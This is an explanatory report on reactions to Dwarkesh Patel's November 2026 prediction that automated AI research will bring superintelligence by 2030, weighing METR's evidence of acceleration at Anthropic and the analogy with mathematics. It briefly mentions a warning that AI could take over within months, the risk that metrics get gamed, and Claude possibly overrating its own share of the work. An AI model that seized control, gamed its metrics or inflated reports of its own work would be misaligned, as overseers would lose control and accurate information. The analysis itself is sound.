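# Reception of Dwarkesh Patel's prediction of an AI research explosion amid talk of an AI bubble

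## What Patel predicted in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI systems would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030. He made the prediction in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), calling it "a wild claim" that he had not believed a couple of months earlier.

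The claim depends on a feedback loop. AI may become able to do AI research. Better AI would then arrive sooner and do the next round of research better still. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated such a loop at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, well before today's systems existed. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, mentions the debate in a note for his sponsor.

Patel published the essay while AI shares were falling, a day after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. His readers knew him as a doubter, so the forecast was also a public change of mind.

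### Who Patel is

Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a series of long technical interviews, many with people who build AI. His guests in autumn 2025 included Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, both early members of OpenAI. That year he also discussed his book *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025, on the Limitless Podcast. In February 2026 he asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why the company did not spend more on computing power, and Fortune (2026) ran a story on the answer.

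Patel is not an AI researcher, as he has said himself, but researchers argue with him in detail. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with a popular post Patel wrote in June 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered the same post almost point by point. Patel also pays for his own experiments, including a study of what had improved the early stage of model training since 2019, for which he spent perhaps as much as $100,000 on computing.

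Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, among others, for working with him on the November essay. Larsen is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which superintelligence arrives quickly, so Patel's forecast is not fully independent of that group's forecasts.

### Three predictions in one

The headline, superintelligence by 2030, contains three predictions that can fail separately.

The earliest development Patel predicted was AIs "as good as the best humans at AI research", which he wrote were "only a couple of years away" and "possibly only a couple of months away".

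Patel wrote that automating AI research "will compress so much progress into a single year" that AI would soon pass a much higher bar. On 24 November, he and his general manager, Max Farrens, went through readers' criticisms in the episode *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel said he imagined as much progress as there was between OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026), which is roughly six years of ordinary progress in one.

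The last is superintelligence, meaning AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". He expected it "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year". In the later episode he was a little more modest, saying that by the end of the compressed year AI would be generally capable in the way humans are, and on track to overtake them rapidly at everything. The difference between these descriptions matters for scoring the forecast.

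Patel's dates leave little room for delay. If parity takes two years, it arrives in late 2028, and a year of compressed progress after that ends in late 2029. For superintelligence to arrive in 2027, parity would have to come almost immediately and the compression would have to finish in under twelve months. Patel gives no probabilities in the prediction and doesn't specify whether 2030 is his median estimate or closer to an outer limit.

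Objections to the essay undermine its forecast to different degrees, depending on which part they challenge. Some concern whether AI can do research at all. Cindy Wu, whose criticism Farrens read out in the November episode, argued that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning fuzzy goals into metrics that a system can improve on without gaming them. If she is right, the results of AI research are much harder to check reliably and easily than Patel supposes, which makes it less of a verifiable task. Another objection concerns research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions in mathematics. If either objection holds, AI will not match human researchers by the time Patel predicts, and the rest of his timetable will be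 delayed too.

A critic can also accept parity but reject the compressed year, most obviously because of compute, the computing power that laboratories use to train models, run them and test ideas. Patel told the Limitless Podcast in 2025 that the compute behind leading models had grown about fourfold a year. Six years at that rate multiply compute about 4,000 times, and no laboratory could buy that much in one year. Research effort, meaning thinking and engineering by people or AIs, would have to make up the difference. Most sceptical writing on self-improvement is about whether it could, including the futurist Ramez Naam's essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

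In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) fully agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier to run, without making the models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks AI will take over much of a researcher's job, but that neither the compressed year nor superintelligence follows from this.

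The prediction of superintelligence has a separate weakness, because "every field" includes work that is hard to check. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put 90% on AI reaching the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Some of his remaining doubt was about tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. AI could match the best AI researchers and produce a very fast year of progress, yet still trail the best people in such fields.

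One common complaint does not address any of the three predictions. A reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job where he used AI "in and day out", because Jim did and was not seeing what Patel described. Patel partly agreed, saying that current AIs are worse than humans at almost everything, but his forecast depends on them being very good at one narrow thing.

The dates could also slip even if the reasoning is sound. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of forecasts from his newsletter, points out that laboratories or governments might agree to limit the pace of AI development. Everyone's timelines (forecasts of when a given capability will arrive) would then lengthen.

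### The terms, and a case that separates them

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers by choosing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a broader term for AI helping to build better AI, which in turn helps more. It covers partial help as well as a loop with no humans in it. Because the term is so broad, one person may say that RSI has begun and another that it is years off without disagreeing about any facts. Mowshowitz accepts that RSI has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and progress leading to further progress.

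In an AI research explosion, automated research compresses many years of ordinary AI progress into about one. Other writers call much the same thing an "intelligence explosion" or a "fast takeoff."

In the November essay, superintelligence means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That is a lower bar than Patel set three months earlier, when he wrote of superintelligences each "dramatically more competent than human experts across all fields". The November definition is close to what the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system that could automate all white-collar work.

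An AI bubble, finally, is a condition of markets. It exists when AI share prices and spending exceed what the resulting earnings will justify.

If AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code but people choose every experiment, the laboratory has recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a partial sense, because AI is helping to build its own successors. Lambert prefers to call this "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling", a plainer name that has the advantage of implying less. The laboratory has only partly automated AI research, since people still choose the experiments.

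Whether the laboratory has a research explosion depends on how fast its research goes, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of that speed. Suppose writing code used to take half of the laboratory's working time. If AI cuts that to nothing, the laboratory works twice as fast, but it can't speed up further unless the other half also takes less time. To do six years of research in one just by eliminating coding time, coding would need to have taken five-sixths of its time.

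Patel pressed Amodei on this point in February 2026. He said that compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, already write "all the lines of software", and that the number of lines is a poor measure of the gain in productivity. Amodei agreed. He said AI was by then writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but called that a very weak criterion. He considered it a much bigger step for AI to do 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters and writing memos, and a further step for it to do all of them.

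We can't learn anything about superintelligence from the laboratory's code, because its models might still be very bad at surgery or diplomacy. We also can't tell from the code whether investors have overpaid. Amodei told Patel that he was confident of the technical milestone but less sure when the revenue would come. Fortune reported that he was holding back on spending for this reason, since a small miscalculation could be ruinous.

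### How Patel changed his mind

Patel had stated his earlier view publicly several times. In an essay published on 2 June 2025, he explained why he did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, was imminent (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show, and rated them "5/10" at it. It bothered him more that they never got better. An employee who gets feedback improves over months, whereas a model starts each session with the abilities it had on the first day.

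He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving a student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written notes to the next student, who has also never played. He said no notes would be good enough for this to work. He called the missing ability continual learning and said its absence was "a huge huge problem".

In that essay, Patel gave the years on which he would take an even bet. He chose 2028 for AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up missing receipts. He chose 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work, and his example was a video editor who after six months understands what the channel needs. He told the Limitless Podcast the same year that he saw a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

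In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel disputed an argument he had heard from people who expected a fast takeoff, that laboratories could train a model into a superhuman AI researcher and then set a million copies to work on the problem of learning from experience. He compared this to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that such a system could discover the recipe for AGI "while not having the basic learning capabilities that children have". He expected AGI within "the next decade or two", and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

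Patel wrote in November that if anyone had asked him in early 2026 how far off superintelligence was, he would "probably" have answered "at least the better part of a decade". His change of mind could have distorted this recollection, but earlier evidence supports it. The best evidence is his December essay, which gave dates that were, if anything, later than the ones he remembers. In the February interview, he also asked Amodei why he thought human-like AI was one year away and not ten, though an interviewer's question is weak evidence of what the interviewer believes.

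Patel's doubts lasted into the summer. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from early August 2026, he returned to the saxophone students and still denied that AIs could do whole jobs as well as people if all they carried from one session to the next was a file of notes. A few days later, introducing the podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode, he wrote that he had "historically been skeptical" of runaway self-improvement because he expected shortages of compute and of data from human experts to hold it back. In September he recorded a debate on the question, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. Later that month he asked Noam Brown what AI's run of results in mathematics implied for AI research. By mid-November he had changed his mind, which he said had happened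 in the previous three months.

Patel did not change his opinion of continual learning. On 24 November he still said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, but could not be his video editor, the job he had bet on in 2025. He gave up the belief that an AI must learn the way people do before it can do AI research. He had concluded from mathematics that a narrow system can achieve a great deal where answers can be checked, and he now thinks that AI research is checkable enough. He expects the narrow system to then find the improvements that make its successors general.

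This is nearly the argument he had found so implausible eleven months earlier, and readers had made it to him even before that. An *AI 2027* co-author replied to the June 2025 essay that superhuman coding would speed up research so much that on-the-job learning, which might feel like a 2032 invention, would arrive later in the same year. Greenblatt predicted in his reply that AI research would be fully automated before AI matched the best humans at learning on the job.

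Patel adopted a position that others already held, and his change of mind is not in itself new evidence for it. Mowshowitz thinks the recent revisions are in the right direction, but says that many of them "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". He connects the revisions to an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. Patel cites that assessment, but it appeared only eight days before his essay, so it cannot explain much of a shift that took three months.

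### Events from 5 to 27 November 2026

- **5 November:** METR publishes its assessment of how far AI has sped up research at Anthropic.
- **12 November:** NVIDIA announces Huang's resignation, which follows a personal scandal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*.
- **13 November:** Patel publishes his essay.
- **18 November:** Mowshowitz surveys the new timelines of Patel, the AI Futures Project and others.
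- **20 November:** Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays the AI safety researcher's warning that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.
- **24 November:** Patel releases his replies to objections.
- **27 November:** Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosts Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and above 50% respectively.

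## How much AI was already speeding up AI research

Patel begins by arguing that AI "is already dramatically speeding up further AI progress at the frontier". His evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each published about themselves in September. If he is right, the feedback loop is already running and the argument is about its speed; otherwise, he is predicting a loop that nobody has yet seen start.

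METR's assessment is by far the strongest of the three because METR tried to measure how fast the models were improving. The company figures he cites only describe how much staff used AI and for what.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, a little over eleven weeks, which Patel rounds up to three months. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR never tried the company's unreleased models or asked to. It relied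 on Anthropic's own records of those models' scores.

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified if someone can state in advance what counts as success. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Patel says progress on such tasks is "2x what it was a year ago", and in that passage he does not mention the range or that some of the team disagreed.

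Part of the evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Single benchmarks are poor at tracking progress over years, since a test that is too hard for one generation of models may be trivial for the next. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts old and new models on one scale by estimating both how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

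The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. A more basic problem is that a point on a capability index has no natural size. Whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down depends on what one assumes about the spread of difficulty among the tasks. When METR varied that assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

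The estimate also fell, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation is a reason to doubt the doubling.

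At 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain, so the benchmark trend alone can't establish a doubling. METR based its judgement partly on evidence the public has not seen.

METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it place these models on the same timeline as the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They do make a lasting change of pace more likely than a single jump, but outsiders cannot check those data points, at least until Anthropic releases the models.

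METR also listed a possible slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high, since a slow baseline makes any later pace look faster.

### Why METR credited AI

A faster pace could have several causes, and compute is the most obvious one besides AI. Anthropic trains on more compute every year, but that steady growth was already part of the old rate of progress. Compute could explain a faster rate only if its growth had sped up, and METR was confident that it had not.

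That leaves people, methods and AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that coding a single idea could once take up to two days, so some experiments were never run, and that staff working with AI now tested many more. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, since a laboratory that tests more ideas should find more that work. Another employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

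METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. This timing fits Anthropic's figures, which show Claude leading less than 1% of the company's research and development work as late as February. METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

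In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and brought their forecasts forward largely because of it. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 also gives about 1.7. METR's range for the true acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. Patel's premise that AI is speeding up AI progress holds across that range. His word "dramatically" fits the middle and top of the range, but not the low end, where the gain is only about a fifth.

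METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. In October 2026, Anthropic had recursive self-improvement only in the partial sense.

### What the companies counted

At the start of the summer, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were running about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code on their own for long stretches. By the end of August, these researchers had passed $7,000 a day. That is nearly three doublings, which agrees with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers had reached $23,000 a day by November.

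The dollar figures measure how much AI the staff used, which is an input to research rather than a result. Emberson values that usage at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges outside developers, and OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. A researcher who sets five agents on the same problem and keeps one answer has used five times as much as a colleague who needed one agent, but has learned no more. The heaviest tenth of users are also not typical of the staff.

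OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that Patel cites, warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". OpenAI added that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that the findings matched a broad impression among its staff that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. The same post reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, argues that this does not show research had become three times faster, because the number measures how long agents ran and not what they discovered.

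Five days after Patel's essay, OpenAI (2026), in a second post titled *Research acceleration*, sorted its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. It counted agent usage as an input. The outputs included lines of code, experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch index, the only one of these that measures how good the models are. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models efficiently). In September OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two accounts are compatible, because the intern works under human direction and the 46% counts work that agents finished alone, but they show that human direction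 still matters a lot.

Anthropic's figure comes from an attempt to measure the share of research work that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track this share, along with the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories under broader headings. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over.

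The ratings use Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none of it was at AL5.

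A person still gave the instruction and watched over the result, so "leads" does not mean that Claude decided what to research. Anthropic's own model made the ratings, which is a weakness because Claude might rate its part in the work too generously. However, a constant bias of that kind would not produce a rise from 1% to 26% in six months. Anthropic said it planned to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these measurements.

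The share of tasks that AI leads, like the share of code it writes, does not measure the speed of research, even if the share is accurate. If all tasks took equal time and had to be done one after another, eliminating the time spent on the 26% that Claude leads would make the laboratory about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, since supervising Claude takes time and Claude may lead mainly the less important tasks. Claude may also lead some tasks that would not otherwise have been done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an earlier account of the same trend, gives as an example of such work over 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. These fixes are useful, but finishing them in a month does not bring the next model four years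 closer.

Anthropic's other internal figures vary so much that they can hardly be measuring the same thing:

| What someone measured | When | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, against 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output with AI, against no AI | March 2026 | 4 |
| Staff's own estimate of their speed with the best internal model | October 2026 | 12 |
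| METR's estimate of how fast the models improve, against the earlier rate | October 2026 | 2 |

Anthropic called the first figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than the second. The third comes from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It is consistent with the fourth, because a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run, and the experiment may fail. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly a tenfold speed-up in research labour.

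### Redacted evidence and a share sale

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed in a table what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the same grounds but admitted that they made the work harder to check. McCandlish also wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

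METR did not endorse the redactions, and said they left readers relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz thinks METR published only the part of its case that it was allowed to, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR described the redacted material more cautiously. It wrote that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to put it together. A reader with the full report might be more confident of the doubling, or might only understand better why the team disagreed.

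METR had arranged in advance to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers know where the gaps are. They still can't check the estimate of AI's share, which matters most to Patel's argument because a doubling caused by hiring would be little evidence of a feedback loop.

The redactions trouble people more because Anthropic stood to gain from the result. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the company was preparing to go public that month at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company whose product helps to improve itself is attractive to investors. Salvaggio also describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, and METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. In a LessWrong post, *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion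 (2026) also warns that it is in Anthropic's interest to "project an acceleration" before going public.

Anthropic "commissioned" the assessment only in the sense that it asked for it. According to Chan and Huamani's (2026) report for the Associated Press, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and took no fee, although the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

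METR's record suggests that it will still criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the argument inadequate, complaining that Anthropic had relied on a small, badly framed staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also does not seem to have set out to find a doubling, since Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

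Anthropic also has conflicting incentives, since a company close to a safety threshold has a motive to report a lower number. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress meets this threshold when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, for reasons plausibly connected to AI. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that a confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's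 early warning threshold.

Anthropic's August statement is hard to explain if the company had been inflating the figure for investors. By early November its tone had changed, and it wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. Amodei also has a political reason to stress the acceleration, since he called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

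METR's design partly addresses this problem, because METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check on how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. METR's method does little to settle whether Anthropic was selective about the records it showed. An evaluator who tested the unreleased models directly could at least confirm their scores.

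### One company, and tasks with clear answers

METR studied only Anthropic, while Patel writes of progress "at the frontier", which includes several companies. OpenAI's usage figures and its staff's impressions point the same way, but nobody has published an assessment of OpenAI like METR's. This gap weakens the measurement more than the argument for a research explosion, since one laboratory with a working feedback loop would be enough to start an explosion. With data from only one company, it is hard to tell a new trend from a good year, a successful round of hiring or a slow baseline.

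The narrowness of the tasks is a more serious problem. METR said the link between these gains and broader real-world ability was uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but makes the same reservation. The design of the index does not resolve this, because it can only include tasks that somebody can grade. Models are also nearing 100% on Anthropic's benchmarks, and at that point a test no longer separates a large improvement from a small one. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

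The LessWrong post explains why gradable tasks in particular might improve so quickly. Despite the earlier warnings about the redactions and the share sale, invertedpassion argues that a crude form of recursive improvement is under way, and describes a mechanism that doesn't depend on METR's hidden evidence. Laboratories buy thousands of simulated work settings from outside firms, an industry the post puts at $10 billion. For a corporate finance setting, for example, an expert designs documents and spreadsheets, a task that uses them, and criteria for success. The model practises there, and training reinforces what succeeds. invertedpassion argues that AI agents now help with every part of this process, including interviewing the expert.

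This makes METR's attribution to AI more believable, but it also suggests another explanation. Laboratories may simply be buying far more practice material, which would make models improve faster even if AI did not help make it. METR's finding about training compute would not rule that out. The mechanism also favours tasks with written criteria for success, the kind used in a benchmark index. Models trained this way could improve quickly on the index but much less at work that nobody knows how to grade, and the author expects even superintelligence to be uneven in this way.

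Patel can accept most of this. His prediction requires AI to be getting better twice as fast only at the work that improves AI, not at everything, and he believes that most of that work has answers a lab can check.

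## Whether success in mathematics foretells success in AI research

Patel's belief that AI research has checkable answers comes largely from watching AI's progress in mathematics. In the November essay, he argues that AI can now solve famous mathematical problems if someone can state them exactly. He thinks this skill is even more useful to AI laboratories than to mathematicians, because laboratories want methods that work and care little for theory. He therefore expects AI to succeed at AI research as it did at mathematics, with much larger consequences.

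Patel had already used mathematics as a guide earlier in 2026, when he told Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, that developments in mathematics would show what was coming for the rest of the world. His November argument is narrower and easier to defend because it extends the lesson of mathematics only to AI research.

### Problems that AI has solved

By Patel's account, models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and a year later they could barely solve a high-school competition problem. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. By early 2026 they were settling open problems left by Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

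Ten thousand agents worked on the problem, using 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, or about 13 million each. In his interview with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on systems of many agents, Patel estimated that one person would need 4,000 years of ordinary working days to think through the total. Brown told him that a team of agents is less efficient than a single agent, because no member has the whole context, but that it finishes much sooner. He also said that the science of teams this size was not yet very good. That makes it hard to predict how 10,000 agents would do on a problem that is harder to divide.

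A week after Patel's essay, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page note with a formal proof of 17 million lines. Patel's account of mathematics is hard to dispute after that, and some mathematicians go further than he does. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026), a professor at the University of Toronto, assumes without trying to prove it that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of the subject, and asks what mathematicians should do if that happens.

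### What each field wants from its researchers

Patel says that mathematicians want understanding more than answers. The invention of group theory mattered far more than knowing exactly how many pairs among *n* dots can be one unit apart. Many mathematicians would agree. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis says his second-best result is a theorem that is shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right.

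Unlike mathematicians, an AI laboratory puts results before explanations, so it will use a new recipe that trains a model for half the money even if nobody can explain why it works. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory in 15 years. He argues that working through random conjectures does little for mathematics, but that the equivalent in machine learning would be enormously valuable.

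Lambert offers some support for this, since he says the field now judges its best researchers by how well they implement ideas and scale them up on complex systems. But he expects good ideas to become much more valuable than good execution as coding agents take over the engineering. If he is right, AI's existing skills will make laboratories depend more on research taste, at least until AI acquires that too.

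### The transformer, two years early

Patel's main historical example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Earlier models mostly read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so a computer had to finish each word before starting the next. Attention lets a model draw directly on any other word in the text. Patel writes that many researchers had already seen before 2017 that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across longer sequences. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has a half-finished blog post on how someone could have invented the transformer two years sooner. Patel takes this as a sign that AI research offers plenty of easy gains to a system that is very persistent and good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

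The example makes it plausible that the main ideas were available early. It is weaker evidence that an AI in 2015 would have put them together, because Douglas already knows which ideas to combine. A researcher in 2015 faced many other combinations that looked about as promising, most of which led nowhere.

A fairer test would give an AI only what researchers knew at a certain date and see what it proposed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes close. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four research areas, working from literature that stopped at 2025. The benchmark measures how closely the proposals match what the same research communities published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest below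 the human papers on expected success.

Judging proposals by their resemblance to human papers penalizes a brilliant idea that nobody else had. But the reviewers liked the AI proposals least when no human paper shared the idea, so the models do not seem to have been finding overlooked opportunities. Patel could answer that the benchmark scores written proposals, while he has in mind a system that also runs its experiments and continues after hundreds of failures. That is a fair reply, although it relies on persistence rather than a talent for connecting ideas.

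### Ord's objection

Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that machines have been taking over mathematics one kind of work at a time. Computers automated numerical calculation in the twentieth century, software such as Mathematica then took over much of the work of manipulating symbols, and AI is now automating proof. Ord thinks the deepest work lies beyond proof, in choosing questions and opening new fields such as probability theory or calculus.

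Ord argues that choosing good questions is hard partly because there are so many possible ones. A single line in a journal has room for more mathematical statements than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the unit distance problem (the one about dots one unit apart) by working through the list. Even if it could also judge a question's importance, it would not have time to judge them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without first producing the bad ones. Ord sees no obvious way to train AI to do this, because nobody has a reliable score for how good a question is.

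Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask powerful questions, so lacking that ability cannot be much of an obstacle. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI needs to ask deep questions before it can do anything impressive, but a weaker one to Ord, who already grants that AI may come to prove theorems far better than people. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem, which the Clay Mathematics Institute put on a list of seven in 2000. Patel also treats Ord as saying that AI lacks the ability to ask such questions. Ord wrote only that there is "very little evidence either way", and he allows that AI could acquire the ability very quickly.

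Patel's stronger answer is that AI research needs fewer good questions, and Ord's own arithmetic supports him. Ord measures the information in a question by taking the number of bits needed to write the full answer as a statement and subtracting the bits that the answer itself supplies. If a theorem takes 500 bits to state, asking whether it is true supplies 499 of them, because a yes-or-no answer adds only one. But many questions in AI research ask for an object that may take a great many bits to describe. "Find a training recipe that beats the current one on this test" is a short question with a very long answer, so by Ord's measure the answer supplies nearly all the information.

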